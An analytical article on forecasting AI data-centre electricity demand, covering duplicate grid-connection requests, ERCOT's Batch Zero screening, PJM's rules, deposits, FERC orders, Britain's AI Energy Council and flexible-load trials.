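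Companies used to pay for most of this spending from their own earnings. The IEA reports that in 2026 capital spending will use almost all the cash the largest cloud companies generate, so they are borrowing more. The value of most kinds of AI company stopped growing between October 2025 and February 2026 as investors became more cautious. Forecasting electricity use in 2030 therefore requires predicting whether lenders will still want to finance data centres in 2028.

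### What developers know and what they don't

Smith and colleagues tested how much their result depends on individual assumptions. The table shows each change and whether the companies that own or use the servers could resolve the uncertainty.

| Change in assumption | US use in 2030 | Could companies' data resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| **None (central estimate)** | 649 TWh | |
| **15% fewer accelerators** | 578 TWh | Partly, for existing orders and where the chips will go |
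| **15% more custom chips** | 664 TWh | Partly, for the same reason |
| **AI servers last four years, not five** | 590 TWh | Mostly for older servers, less so for new designs |
| **Inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle** | 782 TWh | Yes, for servers now running |

The largest change comes from the last row, where inference servers use 30% of their computing capacity instead of 20% and draw 30% of their maximum power when idle instead of 20%. Together, these changes add 133 TWh, nearly twice the 71 TWh that a 15% cut in accelerators removes.

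The companies that run inference servers can measure both quantities today. Smith and colleagues had to rely on conversations with industry experts, who disagreed about idle power. Some thought it could reach 50% of the maximum in commercial use, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original figure of 20%. A developer that rents its servers may not have the power readings, but its cloud provider should.

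Developers could also tell forecasters how they divide their computing between training, inference and research, how much energy typical agent tasks use, and which sites they have paid for. This would improve estimates of electricity use now and over the next two or three years, when most of the equipment will be of kinds that companies already own or have ordered.

It would help much less with forecasts for 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic don't know how many businesses will pay for agents by then, or whether their researchers will find an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing. They also don't know what lenders will charge, how quickly memory makers will expand or whether governments will limit the pace of AI development. Smith and colleagues' range of 521–843 TWh leaves out technological breakthroughs and major changes in markets, regulation or power supply, so the real uncertainty is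 wider.

Adding up developers' plans can also overstate demand, because developers compete for the same customers. Suppose three companies each expect to win 40% of a market that will need 50 GW. Each plans for 20 GW, and any one of them could be right, but together they plan for 60 GW. A utility that trusted all three would prepare for 10 GW more than the market needs, even though no company had exaggerated or filed a duplicate request.

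## Whether developers' own figures would improve power planning

A developer knows which of its connection requests are duplicates, even though it may not know how much power it will need in 2035. If the owner of the 1 GW campus in the earlier example applied to five utilities in different regions, each utility would see a plausible request for 1 GW, but anyone who added up the five queues would count 5 GW.

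No utility can correct for duplicate requests on its own, because each sees only its own queue. A utility could count every request at a fifth of its size, but a developer that had applied only once would then have its 1 GW counted as 200 MW. That developer would have good reason to apply in five places next time.

### How a data holder could match requests

An independent data holder could find the duplicates without publishing anybody's sites. No such body covers the whole United States, but one could work like this:

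1. Each developer lists the campuses it plans to build and, under each campus, the sites it is considering.
2. Each utility reports the connection requests it has received, with the applicant's parent company and the location, size and start date.
3. The data holder matches the two lists and asks about any request that appears on only one of them.
4. It tells each utility how many alternatives there are to each request in its territory, but not where they are.
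5. It publishes totals for regions with enough developers to hide each one's plans.

The utilities' reports are a check on developers that leave a site off their lists. The parent company's name matters because developers often apply through subsidiaries. The data holder would also need a rule for campuses that owners split into several smaller requests. The grid operator PJM proposed such a rule in August 2026 as part of a plan for power emergencies. According to Power Magazine, the rule would sometimes count affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as a single load.

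In the example, each utility would learn that its request was one of five. If each then planned for 200 MW, the plans would add up to the right total, but each would be wrong, because one utility will have to supply 1 GW and the other four nothing. These errors partly cancel out when a planner is deciding how many power stations a large region needs. If the region has requests for 50 such campuses, each with an independent 20% chance of going ahead there, the planner should expect demand of 10 GW, and actual demand will be between 7 and 13 GW nearly four times in five. A utility deciding whether to build one power line can't rely on averages and needs the developer to choose a site. The data holder would therefore be much more useful if developers also had to choose by a fixed date.

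### How Texas discounts its queue

Companies could once join the queue to connect to the Texas grid just by filling in a form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. By August 2026 they had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that about 90% of this was for data centres and that experts think much of it may be speculative or duplicated.

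Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports ERCOT's figures for April, which show that few of the projects were far advanced.

| Stage in April 2026 | Load | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **No studies submitted** | 321 GW | 72% |
| **Under review by ERCOT** | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| **Met ERCOT's planning requirements** | 22 GW | 5% |
| **Approved to switch on, not yet running** | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
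| **Running** | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

ERCOT has to turn these requests into a forecast. In April, it used data from the utilities to project that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. ERCOT (2026) wrote that few people in the industry found the 2032 figure credible.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's regulators two ways to lower the forecast. The first, a historical discount, would reduce new requests according to how many of the computing projects due to switch on by March 2026 had done so. ERCOT had used historical data before, in forecasting 60 GW of additional demand by 2031, as RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported. The second would count only the projects that did best in a new screening process called Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second, and the regulators chose it in June.

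Batch Zero covers projects of 75 MW or more, which ERCOT sorts into three groups. Mature projects that have completed their studies get all the power they asked for. ERCOT studies the second group together to see how much of its demand the grid can reliably serve, and defers the third group to a later batch. ERCOT expected just over 100 GW of the about 450 GW requested to qualify for the first two groups.

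This screening is fairer than a historical discount because it doesn't penalize a serious developer for other developers' failed projects. But a developer with enough money could advance two alternative sites far enough for both to be counted. Even 100 GW exceeds the state's record demand of 85 GW, so the screening has not yet produced a figure that a cautious utility could simply build to.

Governor Greg Abbott then delayed the results by telling ERCOT on 3 August to verify data-centre projects before advancing them. ERCOT announced the same day, in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that it would miss its 7 August deadline for classifying the projects. It issued conditional classifications on 3 September, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). An audit followed, as Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. The forms on ERCOT's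 *Large Load Integration* page include statements that a representative of each project must swear to, which makes a false answer riskier than it was on the old form. ERCOT aims to file its report by 10 December.

### How PJM discounts duplicates

Since 30 June 2026, a utility that wants PJM to add a large load to its forecast has had to ask the customer whether it has made other requests for the same project, inside or outside PJM's territory. Projects that already have a binding service contract or a construction commitment are exempt. If the customer doesn't reply, PJM (2026) counts this as evidence that the request is a duplicate. If the utility reports a duplicate without giving the number of sites, their locations and the megawatts involved, PJM drops the request.

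PJM aims to discount the remaining duplicates in proportion to the number of sites. The 1 GW campus would count as 200 MW at each of its five sites, or more at a site that already had permits and less at the others.

Utilities often sign confidentiality agreements with data-centre customers. These agreements must now let the utilities share the details with PJM, as far as state law allows, and PJM must combine or anonymise the figures before releasing them. Within its own territory, PJM therefore already does much of what an independent data holder would do. It cannot see ERCOT's queue, so it relies on what customers tell their utilities about requests they have made elsewhere.

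PJM also separates firm requests from non-firm ones. A firm request must have money committed to it, along with a binding contract, a construction commitment or a long-term supply deal. Only firm requests can enter the forecast for PJM's capacity auction, where it buys supply for the next few years. PJM used an earlier version of this test for its January 2026 forecast, Power Magazine reported. Expected peak demand for the year starting in June 2027 was 4.4 GW lower than in the previous forecast, and the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* took this as a sign that the test was working.

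It probably was, but PJM moves uncommitted projects to later years instead of removing them, so some of the 4.4 GW may come back. The test also didn't stop utilities from asking for more. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) puts the large loads utilities wanted PJM to add for 2030 at about 60 GW, compared with about 33 GW in the previous year's forecast.

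Utilities have their own reasons to submit high figures, because they generally earn a regulated return on what they build. PJM's new rules therefore allow for an independent forecast by a consultant, with a range around it. PJM averages the utility's figure with the consultant's central figure and one reflecting the state regulator's views, but leaves out the utility's figure if it falls outside the range. A utility can still raise the result by exaggerating, but not by much. Suppose the consultant expects 8 GW, with a range of 6 to 10 GW, and the state regulator agrees on 8 GW. Submitting 10 GW would raise the result to about 8.7 GW, but submitting 11 GW would leave it at 8 GW.

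PJM will also publish a report each spring on how accurate past submissions were, according to the slides for PJM's *Manual 19* (2026). A utility that inflates its figures this year may face a larger discount next year. The first forecast under the new rules is due in January 2027, so the rules' effect on duplicates is still unknown.

### Deposits and minimum payments

Both grid operators also look for financial evidence, which discourages duplicate requests only if a company loses enough money by dropping one. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) explains that Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, led to financial and disclosure requirements for loads of 75 MW or more. These include a study fee of at least $100,000. A 1 GW AI campus costs roughly $45 billion, including its computers, so five such fees would hardly affect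 the developer's plans.

A larger deposit could lead developers to file fewer requests. In an invented example, each utility has a 30% chance of offering an early connection, and the developer gains $100 million if it gets at least one offer. The first request is then worth $30 million. The second helps only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $21 million. The third adds $14.7 million, the fourth $10.3 million and the fifth $7.2 million. If the non-refundable deposit were $5 million per request, the developer would still file all five. If it were $15 million, the developer would file only two.

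If the $15 million is refundable, however, the developer loses only the cost of tying up the money, which is about $2.5 million a request at 8% a year for two years, so it would again file all five. A utility can keep part of the deposit when a developer withdraws, or spend it on studies and construction as the project advances. PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Draft* (2025) lists non-refundable deposits and payments for studies as examples of commitment.

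Minimum payments address a different problem, customers requesting too much power at one site. Under a "take or pay" contract, the customer pays for a stated share of the power it requested even if it uses less. If the minimum is 85%, a developer that expects to use 500 MW can request up to about 590 MW without paying for unused power. If it requests 1 GW, it pays for 350 MW it doesn't need. But these payments apply only after the customer signs a contract, so they do little to prevent duplicate requests earlier in the queue.

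Ohio provides the clearest measured effect on a queue. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved terms that require large new data centres supplied by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's requests from data centres then fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Developers were evidently unwilling to pay for the rest on those terms, but some may have taken genuine projects to states with easier terms, so the drop doesn't prove that all the withdrawn requests were speculative.

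In Texas, a sister company, AEP Texas, asks customers to prove they are financially capable, fund construction in advance and show that they control the site. It also makes them disclose overlapping requests. By early 2026 it had contracts for 41 GW of additional load through 2030, mostly for data centres, although the company says the timing will depend on available supply. The load contracted by this one utility's customers equals nearly half of the state's record demand, so even advance funding and signed contracts do not settle how much demand will materialise or when.

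### The federal orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered grid operators to defend or change their rules for connecting large loads. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to PJM, provisionally defines a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site, connected to high-voltage lines. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to explain why their terms were fair without provisions on four subjects, or what changes would fix them:

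- how to apply for service on behalf of a large load, how PJM studies the request and how the site must operate afterwards
- what grid upgrades cost, with a standard agreement to stop those costs from falling on other customers
- new kinds of service for large loads that will limit their use of the grid at certain times
- terms for power stations that serve a large load nearby

FERC chose separate orders over one national rule. Its chairman, Laura Swett, described this approach as legally durable and suited to regional differences, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that past proceedings of this kind have limited litigation.

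Separate rules work less well for finding duplicate applications. A developer could apply in Ohio under PJM's rules, in Wisconsin under MISO's and in Texas under ERCOT's. Better application forms would make each grid operator's records more accurate, but someone would still have to compare records across operators. FERC could ask the operators it regulates to exchange lists of suspected duplicates, and ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority, could join voluntarily.

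### Britain's AI Energy Council

Britain has tried to improve its forecasts by bringing the interested parties together in an AI Energy Council, which first met in April 2025. Two cabinet ministers chair the council, and the UK government's *AI Energy Council* page lists AI demand forecasting first among the subjects the council discusses. Attendees include the energy regulator Ofgem, the system operator NESO, National Grid and EDF Energy, as well as Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the chip designer Arm and the data-centre company Equinix.

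Google is the only one of the five best-known American frontier developers on the attendance list, which does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Amazon and Microsoft supply computing to other developers, so they can report some of the missing demand. They know what a customer has ordered from them, but may not know what that customer is negotiating with other cloud companies.

In June 2025 the UK's AI Energy Council backed a working group on demand forecasting, according to the government's *AI Energy Council minutes* (2025). The group would improve existing models by testing different assumptions, and would focus on inference. Members expected inference to account for most of AI's electricity use. They agreed that some AI work would move from data centres to people's own devices, but not on how much or how soon.

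By the December meeting, participants wanted clearer projections of demand, including beyond the 6 GW already planned for. The UK government minutes record a request for everyone to consider what demand of 6, 8 and 10 GW would mean for supply. These scenarios can help identify which part of the supply would fall short first, but the minutes do not present them as a sum of the companies' plans.

The UK government's *AI Energy Council minutes* (2026) for April report 125 GW of demand in the connection queue, compared with a national peak of about 45 GW. Officials expected that removing speculative projects would reduce the figure but still leave a lot of genuine demand. NESO thought 6 GW was manageable and that going further would need more work. The minutes contain no forecast from the working group and no results for the three scenarios. The council's main new task was to form a sub-group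 on flexible load.

Ten months after backing a shared forecast, the council had not published one, though it may have helped its members in ways that the minutes don't record. The developers' absence only partly explains the lack of a published forecast, because the companies that did attend had no obligation to share their plans. Unlike PJM, which can reject a utility's request if data are missing, the council could only ask again.

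### Compulsory reports and surveys

The European Union's reporting rule, by contrast, is compulsory. Owners and operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report energy, cooling, water and other figures to a European database every year. The public sees only totals across sites. The threshold is a thousandth the size of a 500 MW campus, so the rule covers far more than the AI industry's largest projects.

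These reports cover the previous calendar year, so they can't show whether two future sites are alternatives, of which only one will be built. Each report also covers a data centre as a whole, so if OpenAI rents servers in someone else's data centre, the operator files the report and need not separate OpenAI's use from anyone else's.

The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, has started more cautiously, with pilot surveys of data centres' energy use. It can legally make energy surveys compulsory, and federal law allows it to promise to use confidential answers only for statistics. That promise would make it a trustworthy source of national totals, but would also prevent it from telling a utility to remove a particular request from its queue. The grid operators PJM and ERCOT are better placed to do that because they already handle individual projects. It would be sensible for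 grid operators to remove duplicate requests and for the EIA to check, a few years later, how much power the remaining projects used.

### When, where and how flexibly a site will draw power

Even if the queue contained no duplicates, planners would still need to know how quickly each project's demand would grow, because data centres rarely start at full power. ERCOT told regulators in August that 17 large loads at the last stage before switching on would eventually draw about 6.6 GW, but would take about five years to reach that level. If they added equal amounts each year, they would draw about 1.3 GW after the first year. A planner who assumed full demand from the start would overestimate demand that year by more than 5 GW.

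PJM asks utilities how long each project will take to reach full demand, known as its ramp rate, and how much the site's size differs from the power it expects to draw. PJM compares these figures with experience at other sites and may change any that look unrealistic. The customer knows best when its servers will arrive, though that also depends on its suppliers.

The location of electricity demand can matter as much as its size. NESO told the British council that the north of Scotland could take new connections more easily than the congested south-east of England. Some AI work can move north, but inference that requires quick responses is harder to move. A developer could help by saying how much of a planned site's work needs to be near users.

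Planners also need to know how a site responds to grid disturbances. Some data centres disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage dips, and a sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid much as the loss of a power station can. ERCOT identified four groups of large loads that could together disconnect more than 3.2 GW of demand if all approved sites grew to full size. In July, Texas regulators approved rules requiring large loads to stay connected through voltage dips.

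Flexible load could reduce how much a region has to build, if operators can count on it. The Oracle data centre trial described earlier, which cut power use by 25% for three hours, took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centres' power use, ran it with Oracle, Nvidia, EPRI and a local utility. They used a cluster of 256 AI chips running training, inference and other jobs, and first sorted the jobs by how much delay users would tolerate. The software kept every job within its agreed limit.

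If a 1 GW campus could do the same reliably, a utility could plan for 750 MW at the hours of highest demand. But 256 chips, at the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts each, draw about 360 kilowatts, so the campus would be nearly 3,000 times as large. The result also depends on the mix of jobs. A site handling mostly urgent customer requests could postpone less work, and only the companies using the site know what the mix will be.

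Companies at the British council's April meeting supported voluntary flexibility but said that cloud contracts and customers who expect service at all hours limit how flexible they can be. They also said that data centres run essential national services that are hard to separate from other work. Some warned that interruptible connections would deter investors and make sites rely on diesel generators. These are good reasons for planners to ask each site how flexible it is rather than assume a 25% cut everywhere. Batch Zero gives developers a reason to answer, because it offers other routes to a connection for sites that can use less grid power.

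### Secrecy, false answers and changing plans

Trade secrets are an obstacle to publishing site plans, but a weaker reason for keeping them from a grid operator. Utilities already see many of these plans, and PJM's rules show that a confidentiality agreement can still allow checking. Because the data holder would have every developer's plans, one leak could expose them all. It could reduce that risk by collecting only what it needs to match requests, and by deleting the other sites a developer was considering once the developer has chosen one. Developers would also have to send their plans to the data holder and not to each other, because of the competition-law risk.

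False answers are harder to prevent. Under PJM's rule, a developer that admits to five sites gets 200 MW counted at each, while one that hides the other four may get 1 GW. Suppose hiding them brings an advantage worth *G*, and a data holder catches a false answer with probability *q*. A developer that is caught loses the advantage and pays a penalty *P*. Honesty is the better choice when:

*qP* > (1 − *q*)*G*

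The penalty has to exceed the advantage if the data holder catches half of all false answers, but only a ninth of the advantage if it catches nine in ten. Good matching therefore allows much milder penalties, and losing a place in every participating queue might well be enough.

Neither matching nor penalties would help when a developer honestly changes its mind. The utility ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, recently told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional large load by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. A developer might cancel a campus because a customer left, a lender withdrew or a new chip needed less power. If the penalty for changing a plan were too high, developers would tell no one until they were certain, and utilities would lose the years of warning they need.

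A better arrangement would have developers commit money to what they expect to open within about three years, as PJM's test already encourages, and give only a range for later years, which they could revise without penalty. The data holder could then publish the share of each year's predicted load that actually appeared. ERCOT proposed a similar calculation for its historical discount. This share would be a crude measure of any single project, but planners could use it to judge how far to trust the next set of ranges.
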